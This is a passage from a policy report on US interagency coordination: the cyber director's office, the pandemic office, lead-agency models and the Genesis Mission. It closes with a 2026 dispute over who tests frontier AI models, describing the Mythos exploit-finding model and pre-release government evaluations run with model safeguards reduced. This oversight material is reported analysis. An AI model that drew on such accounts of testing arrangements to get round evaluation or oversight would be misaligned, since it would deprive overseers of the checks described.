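The strategy had five parts: defending critical infrastructure, disrupting attackers, using market forces to make software safer, investing in research and skills, and working with other countries. The implementation plan turned it into 69 initiatives and made 18 agencies responsible for them, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Each initiative had a lead agency and a completion date. Biden's AI order used the same method three months later, though the president set its deadlines.

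ONCD planned to judge the overall effort by the percentage of initiatives that agencies finished on time. In May 2024 it reported that agencies had completed 33 of the 36 initiatives due by then. That is a good record for a coordinator who could not order agencies to act, but the agencies had helped write the plan and could avoid committing to work they did not want to do. Many initiatives were also reports, guidance and proposals, which agencies can finish without making any network safer.

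That was the main criticism in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024). GAO judged the strategy and its plan against six features it expects of a national strategy and found four fully present. But the documents lacked outcome measures, such as whether attacks were doing less harm, and estimates of what the work would cost. ONCD's staff answered that it was not yet realistic to develop outcome measures. According to CyberScoop, the office also argued that such measures hardly exist in cybersecurity.

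ONCD's answer has some merit, because nobody knows how many attacks a better password rule prevented, and a rise in reported attacks may only mean that companies are reporting more of them. But GAO had asked the office only to find the initiatives that could be measured this way and start with those. ONCD accepted this recommendation and rejected the one on costs. In July 2024 it promised to assess the initiatives, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open and raised the missing measures again in its 2025 priority recommendations to the office.

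Without outcome measures, ONCD could show that agencies were busy but not that a particular agency's neglect was doing harm. Koskinen had a much stronger figure for the Year 2000 problem, because OMB's percentage measured the share of computer systems that were ready.

ONCD had its strongest influence on agency budgets through OMB. Each summer from 2022 to 2024, the OMB director and the cyber director signed a joint memo listing the cyber priorities agencies should reflect in their next budget requests, and the two offices then checked the requests against it. The July 2024 memo, which MeriTalk reported, covered fiscal 2026 and followed the strategy's five parts. Agencies could not ignore a joint memo as easily as advice from ONCD alone, because OMB would decide how much to request for each agency.

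The 2024 memo also shows how quickly that kind of influence can end. One of the memo's five priorities was investment in a more resilient future. Agencies sent in their fiscal 2026 proposals under Biden, but Trump's administration wrote the final request. Defense One (2025) reported that the request would cut funding for the National Science Foundation's computer science research from $952 million to $346 million. The strategy remained public, and the cyber director still had a legal duty to review budgets, but neither could bind a new OMB director.

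### Staff, money and proposals to strengthen the office

Trump's first budget request left ONCD nearly intact, cutting $2 million and keeping 85 full-time positions, according to Defense One. The White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), the federal budget chapter on White House offices, shows that ONCD committed only $12 million of its $22 million in fiscal 2025, while $9 million expired unused. The office employed the equivalent of 40 full-time staff that year, less than half the number in the request.

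The budget chapter does not explain the gap, but the office had no confirmed director for most of that fiscal year, and a federal hiring freeze began in January 2025. Congress had appropriated the money, though it later reduced the amount. For fiscal 2026, the Senate's draft bill provided $20 million and the House's $18.1 million, MeriTalk reported. The budget chapter lists $20 million for that year, with an estimated 55 staff. The White House requested $17.1 million for 2027.

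In October 2025 former Solarium commissioners, who had continued the commission's work as a private project, instead urged the government to strengthen the director's authority over other agencies. Earlier that year Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, had revived a bill to put the director in charge of a committee that would reconcile agencies' conflicting cyber rules. The bill would have required independent regulatory commissions, which can usually stay out of White House committees, to take part.

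One objection to such plans is Bolton's argument that each new coordinator adds a layer and slows decisions. It is stronger now than in 2018, because ONCD, the NSC staff and CISA all have some claim to lead, but it could equally support taking the work away from the NSC staff. Another objection is that the Constitution doesn't let Congress choose the president's advisers. This is a weaker argument against assigning legal duties to an official, as Congress did with the drug czar's certifications.

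A more practical difficulty is that a stronger office gives more power to whoever holds it. Cairncross was a longtime official of the Republican National Committee, and senators questioned his lack of cyber experience but confirmed him. Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, removed him more than a year later, in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. By then Cairncross had also clashed with other officials over how to oversee AI models. A person familiar with the decision said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

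The Senate had already confirmed his replacement, Davies, as the Pentagon's chief information officer, and a president can generally name an official who holds one Senate-confirmed post to fill another temporarily. The Italian news agency Adnkronos, in *Casa Bianca, silurato lo zar della cybersicurezza Sean Cairncross*, reported that the White House wanted to avoid a deadlock in the Senate, where Democrats were due to take control in January.

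MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* said it was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job. If she does, she will review the cyber budget of a department she also works for. The drug czar may not hold another federal post, but the law that created the cyber director's position has no such rule.

### The pandemic office

Congress created a second White House coordinating office in December 2022, after the mistakes of the Covid-19 response. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) advises the president on pandemics and other biological threats and coordinates the agencies that prepare for them. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* lets the president appoint its director without a Senate vote, so the president can fill the post in a day.

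| | ONCD | OPPR |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of director | President, with Senate confirmation | President alone |
| Staff the law allows | Up to 75 outside the usual rules, plus civil servants and loans | Up to 25, plus loans |
| Power over other agencies | Reviews budgets and advises | Gives "strategic direction" |
| Reports to Congress | Every year | Every two years |
| Staff in 2025 | Equivalent of 40 over the fiscal year | Six in January, none after June |

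The law doesn't specify what happens if an agency head declines to follow the director's "strategic direction," although the phrase suggests authority to give orders. It only "authorizes" agencies to give the director information, and the director needs an agency head's agreement to borrow staff.

Biden took seven months to open the office. AABB (2023), an association of blood banks, reported that the office would take over the work of the White House's Covid-19 and mpox teams and that Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and doctor, would lead it from 7 August 2023. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees, while one of the office's former leaders, writing in Think Global Health, describes a team of more than 20, which may include people on loan. The office held regular meetings of the agencies fighting bird flu, mapped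 federal spending on vaccines and treatments, and wrote a playbook for outbreaks.

Trump's administration inherited six OPPR staff members. In March 2025, Goodman reported for CNN that only one would remain by the end of that week and that it was unclear whom this person reported to. By the end of June nobody was left. Several outlets had reported in February that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, would run OPPR. The office's former leader wrote that Parker never did, and that Parker held an NSC post covering the same subject. Parker's resignation in July 2025, reported in STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, left both offices empty.

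OPPR then had no staff for about a year, although Congress had not repealed the law that created it. The White House told NOTUS that the NSC and two other White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. A president may organise advice that way. As Lawfare reasoned about the cyber director, a law that creates an adviser cannot make the president listen. But few people were involved in the arrangement. Former officials said the NSC had taken over the playbook, but they did not know whether anyone was following it.

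One unfinished safety rule suggests what may be lost when OPPR has no staff. In 2025 Trump paused some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a germ more harmful, and gave OSTP deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to produce new guidelines for researchers. NOTUS found in July 2026 that OSTP had still not released them. A former official blamed turnover among the staff handling the subject at OSTP and the NSC. The requirement could stall without any agency objecting. A staffed OPPR might not have made OSTP finish, but under Biden the office had helped get policies on biological threats published.

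The administration filled the office again in early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, by borrowing one official, Sara Brenner, from the health department. Former officials called her experienced but thought one person could not do the job. The law did not require more staff, because it sets a maximum of 25 and no minimum.

The law does set dates for the office's reports. The first report to Congress on biological threats was due by the end of June 2024. The second was due two years later, when OPPR had no director to write it. A court might order a president to produce an overdue report, as one did with the climate assessment, but would be far less likely to order a president to hire an adviser. On 30 November 2026 the administration made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. WPXI's *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to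 lead FDA on temporary basis* did not report who, if anyone, would run the pandemic office.

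## Naming one lead agency

The White House pandemic office could go a year without staff because a new administration had little trouble emptying it. An existing department is much harder to empty because it has thousands of employees, an appropriation, and programmes that members of Congress want to protect. Presidents therefore often give a shared task to a lead agency rather than a White House office.

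Other departments remain the lead agency's equals. If it has neither the authority to direct them nor pooled money, it has the usual problem of a coordinator, and its head is usually further from the president than a White House aide. It also has its own mission, and other departments may suspect that its decisions serve that mission first. Sometimes they are right, as with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Adams thought it especially hard to put a czar inside one department when others of equal standing defend their turf.

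The other departments also have practical reasons to hold back. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Civilian Interagency Capacity for Missions Abroad*, which draws on more than three dozen reform studies, reports that civilian agencies are reluctant to divert scarce staff and money from their core missions to shared ones. A lead agency usually has no way to compensate them.

Officials use the term "lead agency" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what the lead can make others do.

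| Version | Case | Legal basis | Power over other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead by label | State Department, postwar reconstruction, from 2005 | Presidential directive | Can ask and plan |
| Lead by function | FBI, Homeland Security and the intelligence director, cyber incidents, from 2016 | Presidential directive | Each leads its own part of the work |
| Lead with binding power | Homeland Security, civilian agencies' networks, from 2014 | Statute | Can issue compulsory directives |
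| Joint programme office | Health and Defense, Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Agreement between two departments, using powers they already had | Two secretaries act together |

### Lead by label in Iraq

In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush signed a directive that put the Defense Department in charge of running the country after the war. The State Department had spent much of the previous year planning with Iraqi exiles. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, told Jay Garner, the retired general in charge of the Pentagon's new reconstruction office, to drop the State Department official who had run that project. The Pentagon had the troops and most of the money, so it could start without anyone's consent. But it had few people who knew how to run a ministry or an electricity grid. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which replaced Garner's office that May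 and also reported to Rumsfeld, struggled to recruit civilians from other departments.

In *Chief of Mission Authority as a Model for National Security Integration*, a paper for the Pentagon's National Defense University, Lamb and Marks (2010) argue that when a problem needs several departments, one of them tends to take it over and work alone. They treat the Pentagon's planning for postwar Iraq as a typical case. They endorse an old joke that "lead agency really means sole agency", because other organisations will not follow a lead agency whose instructions would hurt their interests.

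In December 2005 Bush gave the lead to the State Department instead. His directive told the secretary of state to coordinate and lead government-wide work on stabilising and rebuilding countries after conflict. The department already had a small office for this under a Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization. The directive gave the department no legal power to compel other agencies, and the Pentagon still had far more people and money in Iraq. Congress tried to strengthen the coordinator in 2008, but Lamb and Marks point out that the new law only let the State Department monitor, plan and coordinate. It gave the department no control over operations or budgets.

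Provincial Reconstruction Teams had the same trouble in the field. They brought soldiers, diplomats and aid workers together to rebuild parts of Iraq and Afghanistan, but each member still answered to a home agency. A congressional investigation found that no person or organisation was leading the effort for the whole government. In 2009 the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, the programme's official auditor, concluded that the lack of executive authority over the agencies was central to the programme's failures. An insurgency was also destroying what the agencies built, so better authority alone would not have been enough.

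The State Department eventually gained real control of the American mission in Iraq, but only when its main rival, the military, was leaving the country. According to the Simons Center, an institute at Fort Leavenworth that studies cooperation between agencies, the mission became State-led on 15 December 2011, and an office in the embassy took over all US military activities. The last combat troops left that same week.

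### Splitting the lead by function

In July 2016, Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 named three lead agencies instead of one for responding to major cyberattacks, each with a different job. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, investigates the attackers and tries to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence to both. For a significant incident, the three form a temporary coordination group, but each agency keeps its existing legal powers and control of its own people and equipment.

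The division requires little change from the agencies, since each leads the work it already did. It also means they don't have to argue about jurisdiction during an attack. In December 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had put malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' network software and used it to break into federal agencies, nine of them by the White House's later count. The three leads formed their group within days, with support from the National Security Agency, and in early January 2021 they published a joint account of the attack.

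Disputes are harder to settle when one agency's work interferes with another's. In July 2021 a criminal gang attacked customers of Kaseya, a software company, and locked the computers of hundreds of businesses, schools and other organisations. The FBI secretly obtained the key to unlock them but withheld it for almost three weeks, because it was planning an operation against the gang and did not want to alert it. The gang's sites went offline before the operation began. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau made such decisions with other agencies.

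Whether or not the delay was justified, the 2016 directive gave the agency responsible for helping victims no right to demand the key. Such disputes go up to National Security Council committees and finally to the president. A health agency with the lead on laboratory safety would be in a similar position. Everyone would agree that it was responsible for inspections, but the Army, as the lead agency for field trials, could still ship the crate on Monday.

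### A lead that can give orders

Congress gave Homeland Security much more power over the networks of civilian agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the department issue "binding operational directives", compulsory instructions to protect federal systems from a known or suspected threat. A law passed the next year added emergency directives for urgent cases. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now issues both.

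During the SolarWinds attack, CISA issued an emergency directive on the night of Sunday 13 December 2020 telling civilian agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected software by noon on Monday. It did not need to assemble a committee or get each agency head to agree. In September 2017, Homeland Security had ordered agencies to find products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and to begin removing them within 90 days. Congress banned the products that December.

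Agencies have not fully complied with these compulsory directives. The first, in 2015, gave them 30 days to fix critical weaknesses that Homeland Security found on their internet-facing systems. In 2020 the GAO reported that over about four years agencies had fixed roughly 2,500 of 3,600 such weaknesses on time. The department scanned the systems itself, so it knew which agencies were late. The law sets no fine or other penalty for an agency that ignores a directive. OMB can put more pressure on agencies than the department can, through the budget, and it can revise or repeal directives that conflict with its own policies.

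The power does not cover military and intelligence systems or other national security systems, which the 2014 law leaves to their own authorities. In January 2022 Joe Biden let the National Security Agency issue similar directives for national security systems, which gave a powerful group of agencies a regulator from among its own members. The drug czar's budget review and the national cyber director's role have much the same gap.

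Even so, CISA's directives come closer to passing the three tests than anything a White House coordinator has. A civilian agency that objects to a directive is still legally required to comply unless someone with the power to change the directive does so. That duty doesn't depend on the president's interest, and administrations of both parties have issued directives. But CISA needs enough people to find problems and check the repairs, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

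Most agencies also want what the directives require, which is to keep hackers out of their networks, though they may resent the deadlines. CISA has had less need to order an agency to stop work central to its mission, and the agencies most likely to refuse are outside its authority.

### Operation Warp Speed

Donald Trump's administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. The health and defence departments pooled people, money and legal powers in a joint programme office with its own managers. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, advised on the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. The health and defence secretaries, Alex Azar and Mark Esper, oversaw them together.

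The two departments created the office by signing an agreement and using powers they already had, without a new law from Congress. The health department had vaccine experts and most of the emergency money Congress had approved for Covid-19, while the Army had contracting officers who could sign very large deals quickly. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies. By the end of 2020 the programme had a budget of about $18 billion, and it paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

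The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020 and a second a week later. Pfizer, which made the first with the German company BioNTech, had taken no development money from the programme, but it had a government order worth $1.95 billion. The programme aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month, and many states were slow to give the injections. The vaccines still arrived years sooner than most experts would have predicted at the start of the pandemic.

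The managers could commit the money themselves, which Ridge and Koskinen could not do. The two departments also had little reason to compete, since each had something the other lacked. But Warp Speed was responding to a deadly emergency, with billions of dollars in new money and a result that anyone could count, and these conditions would have helped almost any arrangement.

The administration left the FDA, which was outside the joint office, to decide whether a vaccine was safe enough to use. Peter Marks, the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, had helped conceive the programme but left it within weeks so that he could judge its products independently. In September 2020 the FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose before seeking authorisation. That would make a vaccine before the November election very unlikely. The White House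 held up the guidance containing this standard. On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump complained on Twitter that the standard was a political attack on him.

The FDA kept its safety requirement against the president's wishes. It had the statutory power to refuse authorisation, and it could publish its standard without waiting for the White House. Nine vaccine companies also helped by publicly promising in September not to seek approval before their large trials showed that the vaccines were safe and effective. Warp Speed's managers could move quickly but had no power to lower the standard.

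The joint office was temporary. Biden's administration dropped the name in early 2021, and the Defense Department's role ended that December. A temporary office suits a programme that has finished its work, but a permanent inspection rule would need one that lasts longer.

### An ambassador's authority, applied in Washington

Lamb and Marks wanted a stronger replacement for both czars and lead agencies, modeled on the powers of American ambassadors. After the Second World War, several departments sent their own missions abroad, and in Greece the diplomatic, military and economic aid missions pursued separate agendas. From 1951 presidents made each ambassador responsible for all the missions in the country, and in 1980 Congress put the arrangement into law as "chief of mission" authority. An ambassador now directs and supervises every executive branch employee in the country except those under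 a regional military commander. In *Expanding Chief of Mission Authority to Produce Unity of Effort* (2011), a shorter version of their argument, Lamb and Marks call this essentially the only formal executive authority below the president that extends across departments.

Ambassadors can enforce their authority by limiting how many people each agency posts to the embassy, refusing officials permission to enter the country, and sending home anyone who will not cooperate. They seldom use these powers. Staff from other agencies depend on their own headquarters for promotion, and many see the ambassador as the State Department's representative rather than the president's. The law requires these staff to obey only "applicable" directives, so agencies argue over which directives apply. Military commanders and intelligence officers give ambassadors the most trouble. The Pentagon has sought to run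 some counterterrorism operations without the ambassador's explicit agreement, saying that it needed to act quickly.

Despite these limits, Lamb and Marks propose extending the model to problems that cross borders or have no obvious home, such as piracy or North Korea's nuclear weapons. A "Mission Manager" would take charge in five steps.

1. The president decides that a problem is nationally important and that no department could solve it with others merely helping.
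2. The president chooses a manager, whom the Senate must confirm.
3. The manager assembles a small team from several agencies and writes a strategy with its costs and risks, which the president approves.
4. The manager directs departments to carry out the strategy. The manager's authority is "presumptive", meaning that departments must treat an order as valid unless the president overrules it.
5. A department head who believes that an order would do grave harm to other important missions can appeal to the president.

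Congress would have to legislate, because an official with power to compel departments needs a post established by law and only Congress can provide lasting funds. Lamb and Marks warn Congress not to add escape clauses. The 2004 law that created the Director of National Intelligence required the president's guidelines to respect the statutory responsibilities of department heads, which let departments reject the director's initiatives as intrusions on those responsibilities. In 2008 Bush tried to limit use of this loophole to cabinet secretaries, with disputed results.

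Lamb and Marks argue that the plan is not too radical, because ambassadors already exercise such authority and the committee reviewing foreign investments already sends its hardest disputes to the president. They also argue that talented people would still accept cabinet posts with less power, since military service chiefs kept accepting their jobs after a 1986 law gave control of joint operations to regional commanders. They would leave a mission that is mostly military or mostly diplomatic with the department concerned.

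Lamb and Marks are less convincing on the president's workload. They expect few appeals, because a secretary who brought petty complaints would lose credibility with the president. They say the remaining disputes would be ones a president ought to settle, such as Bush's decision in 2007 to send more troops to Iraq despite the strain on the Army. But a secretary could comply slowly without appealing, and an official several levels down would still know who decides promotions. Lamb and Marks see this weakness in the ambassadors' position, but presumptive authority would not remove it. It also would not ensure that presidents chose capable managers, though Lamb and Marks reply that capable people still need authority and that a manager with real power is easier to hold responsible for failure.

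Congress has not adopted the idea. Its most useful part for a safety requirement is the appeals rule, which requires the department that objects to go to the president. A manager in charge of laboratory safety could order the Army to hold its crate, and the Army would have to appeal. But if the president had appointed a manager to speed up the field trials, the health secretary would have to appeal and show grave harm to some other important mission. The manager could not waive an inspection required by statute, since the orders would have to stay within existing law. The draft wording has no rule on whether an order takes effect while the president considers an appeal. If the Army could ship the crate in the meantime, the health secretary might win the appeal after the samples had arrived.

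### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration went back to a lead agency without binding power in November 2025, when it created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that began the programme, splits its leadership. The energy secretary carries out the mission "within DOE", the Department of Energy, and builds a shared computing platform from the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the NSTC. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the programme day to day.

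Official descriptions differ on who leads the Genesis Mission. On the day of the order, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) described it as "led by the Department of Energy". By July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as "led by the White House" and said that what began at Energy now involved the whole government. The order supports either description. It also gave David Sacks, then still the AI czar, a role in arranging partnerships with companies.

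Neither leader can command another department. The order does not change any agency's legal powers or OMB's role in the budget. Participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on the mission's chosen problems, but only as far as the law, their own missions and their appropriations allow. In practice, agencies join because they have projects that could use Energy's computers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, plans to use them with its health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier.

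#### Money

The order set no budget, Scientific American noted at the time. The Energy Department announced $320 million for AI work in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, and in March 2026 it invited research teams to compete for another $293 million. In July more than 15 agencies together committed over $5 billion, and each agency keeps control of its own share. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year, and that the NSF promised more than $400 million for 20 test sites.

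Part of this money depended on budgets that Congress had not passed. The administration had also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion in 2027, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). An agency facing such a cut has a reason to present research it already planned as part of the president's favoured programme, so the total may overstate how much new work the mission has produced. The nanotechnology initiative's tally of safety projects shows that such counts can be unreliable when nobody checks them.

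Congress was less supportive than the agencies. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft instead capped funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. In November 2026, the department was still funded by a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. That month, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* quoted Gil as saying "we are limited by funding". He said the mission would take a decade and could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

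#### Results after a year

The Energy Department published 26 research challenges in February 2026, and the list had grown to 33 by July. The department has unveiled the platform. It received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in all 50 states, Gil said in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, and companies and other partners promised computing and technology worth $2.5 billion. This is a strong first year for a lead agency with no power over its partners. But these figures count participation, and it is too early to expect many discoveries. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which will be hard to measure. The order requires the energy secretary to report on progress every year to the president, through Kratsios and the OMB director, so the department running the programme also writes the main assessment of it.

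The Energy Department's real influence over the other agencies comes from owning the computers. The order requires the secretary to set strict security rules for outside researchers and companies, and to vet everyone who uses the platform. The department can enforce these rules by refusing accounts. It has much less control over agencies that contribute data, because the order says only that they should be "encouraged" to take suitable security measures. Controlling access to a shared resource could help enforce a safety requirement, as long as agencies need the resource and can't easily buy it elsewhere.

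But the same department would have to enforce the rule against its own programme. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams had used AI to attack and defend their own systems from the first day. That is good practice, but the testers work for the department that wants the platform to grow. One of the July challenges is to design, test and certify weapon components, including nuclear ones, more quickly. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and the Pentagon will do that work, and both want the components sooner.

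No public dispute over security or safety has yet tested the arrangement. If the Energy Department cut off a Pentagon project for breaking its rules, the Pentagon could take the matter to Kratsios, who could call the two departments together through the NSTC. He could not order either to give way, so the president would have to decide if they still disagreed.

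## The 2026 dispute over who tests frontier AI models

The Genesis Mission has avoided an open fight partly because agencies joined it to get computing time. Testing frontier AI models was more valuable to them, because whoever ran the tests would see the most powerful models before the public did and could influence who got them next. In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department, the Treasury, national security officials and several White House aides all wanted a role in the testing. The competing offices included the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), whose legal job is to coordinate the others.

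The government already had a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Commerce created it in November 2023, at Joe Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised then that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). After the renaming, CAISI still checked whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No statute set out its duties, and companies let it test their models by agreement.

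Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous officials, and people who leak during a turf conflict usually favor one side. The order Donald Trump signed in June, a deleted announcement and a senator's letter are firmer evidence.

### Mythos and a four-day director

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to chosen partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the leaders of large financial firms to discuss the danger, according to the think tank CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Federal agencies scrambled to get access to the model. OpenAI soon released a model with similar abilities,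 also to a limited group.

That same month the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but lost it after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a supply-chain risk. No official has publicly confirmed that this was why Burns lost the post. Mitchell first reported on 23 April that he would leave CAISI altogether, but her outlet later withdrew that line.

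Chris Fall replaced him. If the Post's account is right, CAISI lost its director because of a quarrel it had no part in, between a company and another department.

At about the same time, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly with Commerce. The Information published the official's account only in October, in a report that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised. If the account is accurate, Commerce had offered the White House a share in running the testing office weeks before the two sides were reported to be fighting over it.

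### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them, so every major American developer now took part. The original page, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is gone, but a press-release service kept a copy.

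According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff could see what the models could do without them. Experts from other agencies could join the tests and gave regular feedback through a task force that CAISI convened. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Lutnick had designated CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government for such work, claiming the lead for Commerce.

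A few days later the page disappeared. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* quoted a source familiar with the situation who said CAISI's staff had received no explanation. In August, Gold's CNN investigation *‘It feels like early COVID’* cited sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts could be true if the reason reached CAISI's managers but not its staff. The White House and Commerce declined to comment on the record. Nobody reported that the agreements themselves had ended.

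The White House, meanwhile, had not settled on a position. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models might need to pass a review "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, quickly played this down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody was proposing a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI systems.

### The coordinator takes a side

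In mid-May the Washington Post reported that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI. The opening of the story, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, relies on two people who spoke anonymously about a plan not yet public. One source called the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

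According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, a later summary of several outlets' reporting, the plan came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which wanted a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would treat American safety testing as a weapon. They argued that only a civilian tester could keep the industry's trust while giving the government an early look at new models.

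The argument about trust was reasonable, but also convenient for Commerce, which would lose the work. The fight with the Pentagon gave companies a new reason to be wary of the security agencies, although Anthropic kept working closely with the White House while its case was in court. Commerce also had a competing mission, since its main purpose is to promote economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department because of that conflict.

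An office whose legal role is to coordinate relies mainly on its impartiality and its access to the president. Once ONCD backed one proposal for where to house the tests, Commerce had no reason to accept it as a neutral arbiter. ONCD could not order Commerce to give way, so the disagreement had to go to more senior officials.

One of them was Bessent, who already had his own complaint about Cairncross. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites a senior White House official and several others, all anonymous, who said the Treasury secretary thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure from models like Mythos. The two men had also disagreed about who was responsible for what. Bessent had banks to protect and, as a cabinet member, direct access to the president. Koskinen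 had made cabinet secretaries his partners during the Year 2000 effort, but here a cabinet secretary was competing with the coordinator for his role.

### The order Trump did not sign

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the leaders were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

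Sacks had telephoned him that morning. One official told reporters that the call came "unbeknownst to anybody" and had derailed the order (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. He had left his post two months earlier and had no responsibility for the order, which agencies had spent weeks negotiating.

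According to a leaked draft, the order would have required little. Developers could have asked whether their model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and could then have given the government access to it for up to 90 days before release. The NSA would have led the classified process for setting the threshold. The draft already contained a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. The Next Web wrote that the order would also have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting duties on companies, but the legal analyses of the draft mention neither.

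The objection to 90 days had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but conceded that developers who took part would release their models later than those who did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review every model that might be waiting, noting that companies had released six in a recent three-month period. Some in the industry wanted a 14-day limit, while others wanted much tougher rules. A few days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

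### The June order, clause by clause

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The consulting firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists two notable differences from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The draft had also required direct consultation with NIST's director, and the signed order put the commerce secretary in between. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the vice president, concluded that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed almost the same document.

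The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

| Clause | Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Defend national security and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; defence secretary | Nobody named | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Issue binding directives for civilian agencies' networks | Homeland Security, through its cyber agency CISA | OMB, national security adviser, cyber director | 2 July |
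| 2(d) | Set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws | Treasury | Cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
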